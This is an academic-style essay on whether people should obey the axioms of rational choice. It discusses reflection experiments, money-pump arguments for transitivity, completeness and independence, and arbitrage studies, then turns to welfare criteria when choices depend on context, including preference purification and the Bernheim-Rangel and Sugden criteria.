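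In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment on independence, participants who scored above average on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles with tempting wrong answers, sided with the axiom less often than those who scored below average. The below-average group changed their choices to fit the axiom in 36% of cases and dropped it in 17%. The above-average group changed their choices in 27% of cases and dropped the axiom in 30%. The researchers warn that this is only a correlation, but it is not what one would expect if support for independence came mainly from careful thought.

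A person who adopts a rule after hearing the reasons for and against it still has a reason to follow it from then on, even if she had no opinion about it before, and an adviser can hold her to it. It is harder to conclude that her earlier choices were mistakes. When Benjamin and colleagues asked participants why they had revised their answers, 46% of the replies were that they had made a mistake, but 38% were that answering the questions "made me change what I want". The researchers take the second reply as a sign that people had come to understand their preferences better. It is at least as natural to take it literally, in which case the revised choice reflects a new preference and doesn't show that the earlier one was wrong. Anyone who treats revised choices as a person's purified preferences and uses them to measure welfare has to decide between these readings.

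The argument from reflection is strongest for axioms that people support under several fair presentations. Transitivity comes closest to meeting that standard. Large majorities selected it in both Ohio and Bonn, and people corrected most of their cycles in Ohio and at Cornell. But in Bonn, where regret gave people a reason to choose in cycles, most of the clear violations were intentional. Two experiments give some support for menu independence, while support for independence depends heavily on how the experimenter explains it.

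Benjamin and colleagues also used the second session to check whether reflection led people back to the same preferences. Among participants who faced the same sums of money both times, 72.5% of initial choices and 77.7% of final choices matched across sessions. Reconsidering their answers made these students much more consistent within a session, but only a little more likely to reach the same preferences a few weeks later.

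## What does an agent lose by violating the axioms?

People who understand an axiom and still reject it may have a practical reason to obey it. According to the pragmatic defence of the axioms, anyone who violates them will find acceptable a series of trades that together guarantee a loss. This defence does not depend on what people endorse after reflection. Gustafsson (2022) develops it in detail in *Money-Pump Arguments*, with a separate scheme of trades for each axiom.

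### Preferences that form a cycle

An early example, from 1955, concerns an academic who is choosing between three posts: a full professorship at $5,000 a year, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. When two posts are adjacent in rank, she prefers the more prestigious one because the difference in pay is small. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays $1,000 more. Her preferences form a cycle:

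full ≻ associate ≻ assistant ≻ full

Suppose she holds the contract for the full professorship and would pay at least $1 to act on each preference. The dean offers her three swaps, each for a fee of $1:

| Swap | She gives up | She receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Assistant | $1 |
| 2 | Assistant | Associate | $2 |
| 3 | Associate | Full | $3 |

She now has her original contract and is $3 poorer, and the dean can start again.

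The scheme fails if she knows about all three offers in advance. She can see that if she accepted the second swap and held the associate contract, she would then pay to get the full professorship back, leaving her with her original post and $3 less. She therefore accepts only the first swap, paying $1 for a post she prefers to the one she started with.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a scheme that works on people who plan ahead. In a version with the same three posts, the dean announces these offers at the start:

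1. She can pay $1 to keep the full professorship, which ends the process.
2. If she declines, she can take the associate professorship, which also ends it.
3. If she declines again, she chooses between the assistant and full professorships.

She reasons backwards from the last step, where she would take the assistant professorship. Declining the second offer would therefore make her an assistant professor. She prefers to be an associate professor, so she would accept the second offer. Declining the first offer would therefore make her an associate professor, and she would rather pay $1 to remain a full professor. Yet she could have kept that post for nothing by declining both offers and choosing it at the end. Gustafsson describes a longer version that costs her more than $1,000,000, provided that adding a penny to every option would not change her preferences.

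Preferences can also violate transitivity without forming a cycle. Gustafsson imagines someone who cannot taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in her coffee, or between two and three, but prefers three lumps to one. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent between the cups she cannot tell apart. A trader can break these ties by paying her a cent to go from three lumps to two and another cent to go from two to one. He then charges her five cents to return to three. She ends up with the same coffee and three cents less.

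### Preference reversals

A similar scheme works on people who choose one bet but put a higher price on another. Suppose someone values the long-shot $ bet at $6 and the safer P bet at $4, but chooses the P bet when offered both. A trader makes three deals with her:

1. He sells her the $ bet for $6.
2. He swaps it for the P bet, which she prefers.
3. He buys the P bet from her for $4.

She has no bet and is $2 poorer, and the trader has both bets back.

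This assumes that $6 is both the most she would pay for the $ bet and the least she would accept to sell it. Most people ask more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. If she would pay only $3 for the $ bet but still wanted $4 for the P bet, the trader would lose $1. He can profit only if the most she would pay for the $ bet is more than the least she would accept for the P bet.

This protection may not last. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, found that the gap between buying and selling prices shrank when people traded repeatedly, but their preference reversals did not become less common. Market experience could therefore make people easier to exploit.

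### Options that a person cannot rank

Suppose someone owns a painting and cannot rank it against a violin. She prefers the painting to the painting with a $1 fee, but she cannot rank the painting with the fee against the violin either. She is therefore not indifferent between the painting and the violin, because if she were, she would prefer the violin to the painting with the fee.

She might swap the painting for the violin, then pay $1 to swap back. She never accepts anything she likes less than what she has at the time, but she ends up with her painting and $1 less. The trader cannot count on this, because she might keep the violin instead.

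An agent can avoid this loss by never choosing an option worse than one she has already declined. When she took the violin, she declined to keep the painting without paying, so under this rule she must now refuse to pay a fee to get it back. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a formal decision rule meant to protect incomplete preferences from money pumps.

Gustafsson objects that the rule makes her choice depend on an option she no longer has. Once she holds the violin, she can't get the painting for nothing, so he regards the lost opportunity as a sunk cost. If only the remaining options matter, a trader can exploit her caution by announcing four offers:

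1. She can pay $1 to keep the painting.
2. If she declines, she can pay $2 to keep it.
3. If she declines again, she can take the violin.
4. If she declines that too, she chooses between the violin with a fee of $1 and the painting for nothing.

At the last step, she might choose either option. If she declines the violin at step 3, she therefore risks getting it with a fee and has no chance of anything she prefers to the violin, so a cautious person takes it. At step 2, she might pay $2 or go on to the violin, since she cannot rank these. If she declines the first offer, she therefore risks paying $2 and has no chance of anything she prefers to paying $1. So she accepts it and pays $1 for a painting she could have kept for nothing.

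The rule protects her here as well. If she declines to pay $1, she will also refuse to pay $2. If she declines the violin, she will also refuse to pay a fee for it. She ends up with either the violin or the painting, and neither is worse than paying $1 for the painting.

Gustafsson replies that even if the agent is certain to follow the rule, breaking it later would not be irrational, so she still has reason to be cautious at the start. But her losses depend on what she actually does, and she loses nothing if she follows the rule. The rule also never requires her to act against her preferences, because it only settles choices that they leave open. The threat of a sure loss is therefore a weak argument for completeness.

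### Independence and plans

The argument against violating independence uses a lottery that takes place in stages. Suppose someone with the usual Allais preferences chooses a 10% chance of $2,500,000 over an 11% chance of $500,000, but would take $500,000 for certain over a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000. Her 10% chance is a draw from 100 tickets, 10 of which win.

The draw first reveals only whether the winning ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is not, she gets nothing. If it is, she has a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000, and a trader will offer her $500,000 for that chance. She knows she would accept, so she effectively holds an 11% chance of $500,000. Since she prefers a 10% chance of $2,500,000, she pays the trader a small fee before the draw to withdraw his later offer. She could have had the same lottery for nothing by refusing both to pay the fee and to sell later, so she is worse off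 by the fee whichever ticket is drawn.

Another of Gustafsson's schemes needs no assumption about what she would do with the first eleven tickets. A coin toss decides which lottery she gets:

| Coin | Her lottery | Swap on offer, for a fee of $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2,500,000 |
| Tails | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000 | $500,000 for certain |

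With Allais preferences, she would accept either swap. Before the toss, her chances are 5% for $2,500,000, 50% for $500,000 and 45% for nothing. If she accepts whichever swap comes up, her chances stay the same, but she is $2 poorer. Knowing this, she pays $1 before the toss to cancel the swaps, although she could have kept her original chances without paying.

In both schemes, she pays to have fewer choices later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who depart from expected utility may also pay to avoid free information. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends such payments by distinguishing what it is rational to believe from what it is rational to do.

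Peter Hammond gave the general argument in 1988, showing that independence follows from two conditions: people carry out the plans they make, and each choice depends only on what is still possible. *On The Independence Axiom* points out that someone could avoid exploitation by keeping the first condition and giving up the second. It adds that people who merely predict their later choices are also immune to money pumps, though they may settle for a plan that is worse from the outset than another. But Gustafsson's schemes produce exactly such a plan. The agent pays the first fee because she plans ahead, although planning ahead also keeps her from paying repeatedly.

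Keeping to a plan does prevent the loss. If she decides at the start to refuse every offer and then does so, she keeps her lottery for nothing. The philosopher Edward McClennen calls this resolute choice. The difficulty is that when the trader offers her $500,000 for certain, she prefers to take it. Gustafsson examines several accounts of how she could refuse:

- She might act against her preference, but he thinks this is irrational if the preference already reflects everything she cares about.
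- She might change her preference, which concedes that the original one was at fault.
- She might care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, but he argues that her reasons for making the plan no longer apply.

An example from the economist Mark Machina suggests that people can have good reason to care about possibilities that are no longer open. A mother has one treat for two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about who gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat directly to either child, because a toss is fair. Abigail wins the toss. If only the remaining options mattered, the mother would again prefer a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and she would never stop tossing. Instead, she gives Abigail the treat because Benjamin has already had his chance.

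Someone with Allais preferences needs a similar reason for refusing the $500,000. Wanting to follow her plan seems a weaker reason than fairness, but she might think the risk she accepted before the draw still matters. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) argues that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but that rationality does not require people to be resolute, because it applies to single actions rather than whole sequences of them.

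### Continuity and the remaining gaps

Continuity is harder to defend in this way. Suppose someone values one outcome so highly that she prefers any chance of it, however small, to any sum of money. A trader could charge her a fixed fee for a one-in-a-trillion chance. She would almost certainly lose the fee and get nothing in return, but the loss would not be guaranteed. If she really values the outcome infinitely more than money, paying is also the better choice by her own preferences. Gustafsson accepts that this is only "almost a money-pump argument" and mentions a set of preferences that violates continuity without allowing any sure loss.

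His arguments for the full axioms of transitivity, independence and continuity also rely on his argument for completeness, but his schemes against cycles and against the woman who sells her lottery for $500,000 do not. Someone who protects her incomplete preferences with the rule about declined options can therefore accept that cycles are costly without accepting all four axioms.

In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally define invulnerability to money pumps and show that behaviour can be invulnerable even if it satisfies none of the standard consistency assumptions. They need additional conditions to derive a consistent ranking that obeys the sure-thing principle. Avoiding a sure loss is therefore less demanding than satisfying the axioms.

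Arif Ahmed argues that people with cyclic preferences can protect themselves by refusing any step that could lead to a result they would not have chosen from everything available at the start. The academic would not choose to pay $1 for her post if she could have it for nothing, so she refuses the dean's first offer. Gustafsson thinks her refusal is still irrational, because reasoning backwards from her preferences favours paying. Ahmed replies that people who follow his rule avoid exploitation anyway. Gustafsson considers this beside the point, because he is asking whether the preferences are rational. He may be right, but then he can no longer support his answer by pointing to what the academic loses.

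### Pumps that work by changing the context

To exploit preferences that depend on context, a trader has to control the context as well as the offers. For example, a shopper might prefer a light laptop to a heavy one when she sees only those two, but prefer the heavy one when the dealer also displays a slightly worse heavy model. If she owns the light laptop, the dealer can display the worse model and charge her $1 to swap to the better heavy one. He can then hide the worse model and charge her $1 to swap back, leaving her with her original laptop and $2 less.

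To repeat this, the dealer must control what she sees before each trade, and her preference must change back every time he hides the third model. It may not change back if she remembers that model. A trader who exploits a preference reversal has a similar problem when he offers the swap. If the owner of the $ bet thinks about her prices instead of comparing the bets directly, she will notice that he is offering her a bet she priced at $4 for one she priced at $6.

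Gustafsson's arguments do not apply directly to cases like this. He assumes that the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance and that her preferences stay the same throughout. He also accepts that losing to someone who knows more than you is not necessarily a sign of irrationality. This last point matters for people whose preferences change because the context gives them information. A seller could have money-pumped participants in the sound-system experiment by controlling which two systems they saw, but their losses would have come from poor memory rather than incoherent preferences.

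Gustafsson allows for constructed preferences. On his view, a preference is a disposition to rank two options in a certain way when comparing them. But people who reverse their preferences between choosing and pricing have a different disposition for each task, so it is unclear which one should count as their preference in a money pump.

A person can lose by a change in her preferences even if she foresees it and nobody exploits her. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the sirens and sail home, but he knows that their song will make him want to stay. He therefore orders his crew to tie him to the mast, a humiliation he could have avoided if his preferences were going to stay the same. A shopper who knows that displays sway her might pay someone else to choose her laptop.

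### Experiments with arbitrage

Researchers have tested whether people stop reversing their preferences when it costs them money. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, required participants with inconsistent choices and prices to make the trades their answers implied. According to Loomes and colleagues, participants who lost money every time they reversed a preference quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and applied the lesson to new pairs of bets.

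Playing for real money alone had not had this effect. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reports that participants in Grether and Plott's experiment reversed 56% of their choices of the P bet when they received a fixed payment, and 70% when they played for money. In a study by Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel, participants completed every task twice and played one of their decisions for money in between. Reversals were slightly less common the second time, but the difference was not statistically significant.

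Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz are more optimistic about incentives in *Preference Reversals*. They re-examined existing data and found that choices and prices agreed better overall when participants had a financial reason to answer truthfully. With such incentives, a model of stable preferences and random error fitted the data as well as any model could. But rewarding truthful answers differs from penalizing inconsistent ones, and only the penalty shows people how their answers conflict.

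In 2003, Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren found that the lesson from arbitrage carried over to hypothetical bets on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, where nobody could lose any money. In 2007, Cherry and Shogren obtained similar effects just by explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples, so people can evidently learn to avoid the inconsistency without losing money.

They mainly learned to put lower prices on the $ bet. This fits earlier evidence that people overprice long shots, but some participants may have learned a cruder lesson. Cherry and Shogren found that exposure to money pumps also tended to lower valuations of other unlikely prizes, outside the preference-reversal tasks. People who lose money this way learn that their choice and their price conflict, but not which of the two was wrong.

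Inconsistency leads to losses much less reliably in ordinary markets. Suppose a bet is worth $4 to someone and its market price is $5. If she bids $6, she buys it for $5, loses $1 and has a reason to bid less next time. If she bids $4.50, she has still bid too much, but she doesn't buy the bet, so she learns nothing.

Some improvements in repeated markets may also have little to do with people learning their preferences. James Cox and Grether had participants sell bets in repeated auctions, where the market price was the second-lowest asking price. Loomes and colleagues describe the result more cautiously than Slovic does, as a reduction in reversals. They also note that participants moved their prices towards the previous market price. In these auctions that price is usually below what most sellers ask, so prices tend to fall. Prices for a $ bet have further to fall, because its large prize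 makes a wide range of prices seem reasonable. The two bets' prices can therefore become consistent with people's choices just because participants are following the market price.

Loomes and colleagues designed their own experiment to control for this copying, and reversals persisted. This result supports the view that people became consistent in the arbitrage experiments because someone had shown them the conflict and charged them for it. Outside the laboratory, such obvious money pumps are rare except in confidence tricks, and people usually protect themselves with simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers.

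### Irrationality or a cost?

Gustafsson thinks the academic's preferences are at fault if they could lead her to pay for something she could have kept for nothing, however small or unlikely the loss, and even if she never meets a corrupt dean. This is plausible for someone who keeps a cycle of preferences after seeing all the offers, since whichever post she chooses, she would pay to exchange it for another. It is less convincing for people who can avoid the loss by following a rule, or whose preferences change only when someone else controls what they see. For them, the money pump shows that their preferences would lose them money in certain environments.

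The loss from violating the axioms has to be weighed against the effort of becoming consistent. Suppose a preference reversal costs someone $2 whenever she meets a trader who can exploit it, which happens once in every 1,000 trades. Consistency would save her an average of a fifth of a cent per trade, too little to justify even a few seconds of checking. A bank has much more to lose, because other traders search for inconsistencies in its prices.

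Becoming consistent can also mean giving up something valuable. The mother could satisfy independence by no longer caring whether her children have an equal chance, and someone who cannot rank two careers could invent a ranking. Either change would make the person easier to represent with a utility function, but she might reasonably prefer to keep her preferences as they are and turn down strange offers.

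Consistency also does not protect people from bad deals. Someone whose asking prices all followed from a low anchor, as in the noise auctions, would be safe from money pumps but still be badly paid. A shop that displays a third laptop to sell more of the heavy ones can profit from a single sale to each customer, without leading anyone through a cycle of trades. Whether those customers are worse off depends on which laptop is better for them, which can't be determined from a money-pump argument.

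## How can economists judge welfare when choices depend on context?

To tell whether a shop's display harms its customers, an economist needs a way to judge which laptop is better for each of them. Economists have usually relied on the customer's own preferences, which spares them from deciding what is good for other people. This method fails when those preferences change with the display.

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler illustrate the problem with a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The director has to put the food in some order, and she knows the fruit is healthier than the cake. She could choose the order she thinks will make customers best off, or try to give them what they would choose on their own. But if they take whichever is in front, both orders give them what they choose. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that a well-meaning director has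 to use her own judgement. They call their approach libertarian paternalism because it steers people towards some options without removing the others.

Economists face the same difficulty when they put a money value on what people gain or lose. In a 1990 experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug and said whether they would sell it for each of those sums. Both groups were choosing between going home with a mug and going home with money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the first group and $7.12 for the second. A policy that took away people's mugs and paid them $5 each would make them better off if a mug is worth $3.12 to them, but worse off if it is worth $7.12. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) accept that the gap seems irrational, but point out that this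 doesn't settle whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

People's answers to questions about how happy they are also depend on context. When they judge their lives as a whole, they give more weight to whatever they happen to be thinking about.

### Preference purification

Sunstein and Thaler want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Their standard is what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Hausman calls this general approach preference purification. The economist treats inconsistent choices as mistakes, reconstructs the preferences the person would have acted on without those mistakes, and uses those preferences to measure welfare. The method works only if the reconstructed preferences do not depend on context. If they still change with the order in which a cafeteria displays its food,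 for example, the cafeteria's director cannot use them to choose an order.

Purification is uncontroversial in some cases. Competing energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, and many customers fail to pick the cheapest. They would clearly rather pay less, and an economist can rank the tariffs by price without relying on customers' opinions of them, so she can safely call a more expensive choice a mistake.

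Mistakes are harder to identify when people choose food. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack to receive a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than those who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The time of choosing seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but economists can't tell from prices whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice was the mistake.

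Economists have proposed several ways to reconstruct preferences from choices that depend on context. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin infer a person's beliefs from the bets she accepts, compare them with the actual frequencies, and work out what she would have chosen with accurate beliefs. Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer assume that a shopper has a fixed weight for each attribute of a product, and that she distorts this weight when the product stands out on that attribute. With enough data on her choices, an economist can calculate the fixed weights, but the result can't show that she has them, because the calculation assumes that she does.

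### Correcting a patient's answers

The most detailed method comes from medicine. Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about her health. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, propose a way to correct her answers before the doctor relies on them.

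The survey works like the interview with the traveller who ranked Bangkok between Cardiff and Amsterdam. The patient compares living with a chronic condition with a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills her. She is indifferent when p is 0.9. If death has a utility of 0 and full health a utility of 1, expected-utility theory gives the condition a utility of:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90

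In a second method, the researcher fixes the probability and asks people to name a sure outcome they consider as good as the gamble. The two methods should yield the same utilities, but the first tends to yield higher ones. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker attribute the difference to two biases described in prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. People overweight some probabilities and underweight others, and they are more sensitive to losses than to gains of the same size.

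In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed this formula for the weight that people give to a probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

They estimated a typical γ of 0.61 for gains. The patient's 0.9 therefore has a weight of:

w(0.9) = 0.938 / (0.938 + 0.245)^(1/0.61) ≈ 0.71

She treats a 90% chance of recovery as if it were 71%. If she regards every outcome as a gain compared with death, the corrected utility of her condition is 0.71.

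Loss aversion lowers the figure further. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, give a formula for a patient who compares both results of the treatment with her present condition. Full health is then a gain of 1 − u, where u is the utility of the condition, and death is a loss of u. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates give the 10% chance of death a weight of 0.17 and make losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. If she is indifferent, the two sides balance:

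0.71 × (1 − u) = 2.25 × 0.17 × u, so u ≈ 0.65

These corrections can change the treatment. Suppose an operation has an 80% chance of restoring full health and a 20% chance of killing the patient. The doctor should not operate if the utility of her condition is 0.90, but should if it is corrected to 0.71 or 0.65. Yet the patient's answer implies that she would refuse the operation, since she wanted at least a 90% chance of full health.

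Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker would reply that her answer reflects a bias. They recommend interviews in which patients reconsider inconsistent answers, and would use the correction only when an interview is impossible. In their experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between the two methods. The 2005 study tested five methods on 65 economics students. Prospect theory did better than expected utility when one option was certain, and equally well when both were risky. A survey that compares only risky options might therefore need no correction, and such a survey seems safer than adjusting one patient's answers for other people's average biases.

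Infante and colleagues use the Allais paradox to ask what error the correction is supposed to remove. With Tversky and Kahneman's formula, the step from a 99% chance to certainty has a weight of about 0.088, and the step from 10% to 11% has a weight of about 0.009. This tenfold difference helps explain why people choose the certain $500,000 in one problem and the less likely but larger prize in the other. But these people have just read the true probabilities, and nobody thinks they believe different ones. Their choices seem to reflect false beliefs only when an economist compares them with the choices of someone who maximises expected utility. Many people defend giving extra weight to certainty even after they have heard the case against it, so calling it a mistake assumes that the independence axiom is right.

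In *Merely Means Paternalist?*, Thoma (2023) argues that the method is doubtful even if we accept expected utility as the norm and prospect theory as the correct description of behaviour. One objection is that the utility function in prospect theory may not measure what the method's supporters intend. For example, the patient's caution about a fatal operation may be something she cares about, and a doctor who removes the probability weights removes part of that caution.

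Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest reading of the correction. Economists often have to tidy data to fit a model. If a model of unemployment assigns every worker one home, the economist has to pick an address for people who have two, but she doesn't claim to have discovered where they really live. In the same way, a doctor who needs a single number could use 0.71 without claiming that it already existed in the patient's mind. Sugden later developed this idea, which he calls regularisation. Its advantage is that public decision-makers have to state their value judgements openly instead of presenting them as facts about people's true preferences.

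### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

Infante and colleagues object to purification more generally because it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, but inattention, poor calculation and weakness of will keep it from acting on them. Economists do not believe this literally, but purification still requires people to be able to form consistent preferences whenever they reason without error.

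Psychology gives little support for such a capacity. A dish at the front of the counter attracts attention, and people give more weight to the qualities they attend to. This explains why a customer choosing between cake and fruit takes whichever is in front. Calling either choice correct adds nothing to the explanation.

A defender could reply that purification concerns what people would choose if they reasoned perfectly, even if they can't. Sunstein and Thaler observe that ordinary people lack the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the willpower of Gandhi. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has all three and knows every published fact. In every other way, he is like Joe, an ordinary customer who takes the cake or the fruit, whichever is in front. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choice should reveal what Joe really prefers.

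SuperReasoner knows exactly how each dish would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. If a formula combined these facts into a single correct answer, he could calculate it. But neither economics nor the theory of rational choice gives any reason to think that such a formula always exists. Suppose none exists here, so he cannot rank the cake and the fruit. He has the same feelings as Joe, so he is still drawn to whichever dish is in front. His willpower would help him resist a worse option, but neither option is worse. If he follows his inclination, he breaks no rule of reasoning, and his choice depends on how the dishes are displayed.

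The director wants to know what is better for Joe, and a ranking that SuperReasoner made up would not tell her. Thoma (2020) agrees in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*. If one insisted that a perfectly rational person must have complete preferences, perhaps to avoid money pumps, SuperReasoner could comply by picking a ranking arbitrarily and keeping to it. But using that ranking to judge Joe's welfare would make his interests seem more precise than they are.

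The thought experiment shows that an economist cannot infer an error just because someone's choices vary with an irrelevant detail. It does not undermine purification where the facts settle the answer, as they do for energy tariffs and may do for a diabetic in the cafeteria.

### Joe at the counter and Joe at the mirror

Hausman agrees that nobody has an inner rational agent, but denies that purification needs one. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these ordinary facts show that health matters more to Joe than sweets do, and that Joe would be better off with the fruit. For Hausman, preferences are evidence of what is good for a person, and satisfying them is not itself what makes someone better off. The evidence is better when the preferences are self-interested, well informed and undistorted.

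Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) fill in the story differently in *'On the Econ within'*. Their Joe cares about his health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can stick too rigidly to their resolutions. In the cafeteria, he weighs all this and takes the cake. Later, in front of the mirror, he notices his waistline and regrets his choice. But if he had come to the cafeteria with too little money for the cake, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. Hausman has to assume that Joe's judgment at the mirror reflects his true preferences. Asking Joe which situation best represents him would not help, because his answer could depend on where he was when asked.

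Hausman also suggests eliciting preferences in settings that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that preference reversals show how hard this is, since neither choosing between two bets nor pricing them is obviously the biased method.

Their reply is convincing for a man who values both health and pleasure and sometimes regrets either choice. It is less convincing for a man who wishes he could stop eating sugar whenever he is away from the counter, has tried to give it up, and never regrets choosing fruit. His regrets, plans and failed attempts all support the conclusion that the fruit is better for him. The director would still be judging which of his attitudes to trust, but she would have good reasons for her judgement.

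### Purification as coherence

Purification can also be defined without claims about how people reason. This version requires only that a person's attitudes fit together, however he came to have them. John Broome has described many such structural requirements of rationality. For example, if Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, and believes that the choice is up to him, then he should intend to choose the fruit. Joe's purified preferences are the ones he would have if he met all the structural requirements and his attitudes otherwise stayed as close as possible to his current ones.

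This definition avoids the inner rational agent, but it often fails to pick out a single set of preferences. If Joe intends both to take the cake and to stay healthy, he could become coherent by switching to the fruit or by giving up his intention to stay healthy. Each solution changes one attitude, so neither is obviously closer to the real Joe. Savage faced a similar choice when deciding which of his two answers to Allais to reverse.

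A defender can break the tie with other evidence. Most people agree that good health usually makes a life go better, which favours keeping the intention to stay healthy. This requires Hausman's view that preferences are only evidence of welfare, because otherwise Joe's preferences would be the only relevant facts. It is a sensible way to decide, but it settles the question by common opinion rather than by Joe's own judgement.

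The method also needs a measure of closeness, which requires deciding how to count attitudes and whether giving up a long-held ambition is a bigger change than giving up a passing desire. For some people, the context effect is the only thing to correct. The Joe who values small pleasures intends only to be reasonably healthy, and one slice of cake is compatible with that. Making his choices consistent could mean always taking the cake or always taking the fruit, and the structural requirements do not favour either.

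### Counting only the rankings that hold in every context

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel judge welfare directly from choices, without assuming that a consistent ranking lies behind them. They describe each choice by the available options and the conditions under which the person chose, such as the order of dishes on a menu. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. If the choice between them varies, the economist leaves them unranked.

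Suppose the cafeteria sells two kinds of fruit and two kinds of cake, and Joe always takes the highest available item on one of these lists:

| | Fruit in front | Cakes in front |
|---|---|---|
| First | Apple | Chocolate cake |
| Second | Pear | Doughnut |
| Third | Chocolate cake | Apple |
| Fourth | Doughnut | Pear |

There are six pairs of items. Joe ranks the apple above the pear and the chocolate cake above the doughnut in both columns, so the criterion ranks these two pairs. It leaves the other four unranked, and these are the comparisons between fruit and cake that the director wanted to make. Further evidence can reduce the number of ranked pairs but cannot increase it. For example, if Joe would take a doughnut over the chocolate cake when the doughnuts are next to the till, only the apple and the pear would still be ranked.

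The criterion is more informative about the mugs. A man might value a mug at $3.12 when he chooses and $7.12 when he sells. Taking his mug and giving him $8 makes him better off, while giving him only $3 makes him worse off. For amounts between his two valuations, the criterion does not determine whether he is better or worse off.

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion gives up completeness but never produces a cycle, provided the person would choose something from every menu. If A were unambiguously better than B, B than C, and C than A, the person could not choose any of them when offered all three, because a better one would always be available. The ranking may still violate transitivity if the menu affects his choices. He could reject B whenever A is available and C whenever B is available, yet choose C when offered only A and C.

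An economist can rank more pairs of options by discarding choices that rest on clear mistakes. In 2016 Bernheim proposed that the person must have misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with the information available to him, and that this must have changed his choice. If Joe takes the cake because he has misread its label, his choice does not count. If the cakes hide the fruit from view, the economist may discard every choice from that layout and rank the fruit higher based on the choices that remain. But if Joe sees both dishes and knows what they are, both of his choices count. If a display also tells customers something useful, such as which dish the cook recommends, the economist has reason to trust the choices they make with it.

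### Thoma's defence of the criterion

Thoma sets out a dilemma for anyone who bases welfare on a hidden complete ranking of options. If the ranking is an actual state of mind, people must be acting against their own judgement whenever their choices are inconsistent, which is implausible for most people who choose Allais's pattern. If the ranking consists of the preferences people would have under ideal conditions, it may have little to do with what they want now. For example, a person would no longer want to read or learn if she knew everything, but this does not show that reading is useless to her now.

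Thoma thinks Bernheim and Rangel's criterion avoids the dilemma if welfare depends on people's basic desires rather than their preferences between options. Joe wants to be healthy and to enjoy his lunch. To form a preference between the cake and the fruit, he has to combine these desires, which may be too vague to determine how. If he chooses the same option in every context, that is good evidence that it serves his desires better. If his choice varies, there may be no fact about which option is better for him. On this view, constructed preferences don't prevent economists from measuring welfare, because the desires exist before the preferences do.

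This is the best justification for leaving some options unranked, since it explains why context should matter to the economist without calling anyone irrational. But the evidence it relies on can mislead. Suppose a traveller overestimates the danger of flying so badly that she drives in every context. The criterion then ranks driving above flying unless an economist can identify her mistake in some other way. Thoma also worries that discarding mistaken choices means overruling people about how to achieve their goals. An economist who respects people's goals, even when those goals may be bad for them, needs to explain why she should not also respect their choice of means.

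### More options or more awareness

Robert Sugden compares opportunities instead of outcomes. By his opportunity criterion, a person is better off when her set of options expands. A cafeteria that offers fruit and cake is better for Joe than one that offers only fruit, whatever he eats. The criterion cannot compare a cafeteria that offers fruit and soup with one that offers cake and soup, because neither menu includes everything on the other.

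Sugden addresses his advice to citizens rather than to a planner who wants to improve their lives. People who know that their choices depend on context may still want the freedom to make them. Under this approach, the director does not need to know what Joe would prefer on reflection, and she treats him as responsible for whatever he picks.

This approach respects people who are content with their changeable tastes, but it is less helpful to those who feel unable to control their choices. By its criterion, someone struggling with an addiction gains an opportunity when a nearby shop starts selling what he is trying to give up. The criterion also counts the dealer's third laptop as a gain for shoppers, even though he displays it only to sway them.

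In *The view from Manywhere*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) propose a criterion of self-determination that gives more weight to contextual influences, and they present it partly as an extension of Sugden's criterion. Under their criterion, one situation is better than another if people are aware of more of the contexts in which they could face the same choice. Joe would be better off if he knew that he would take the fruit if the display were different, and could consider the choice from both points of view. A laptop buyer would be better off knowing that she had preferred the light model until the dealer brought out a third one.

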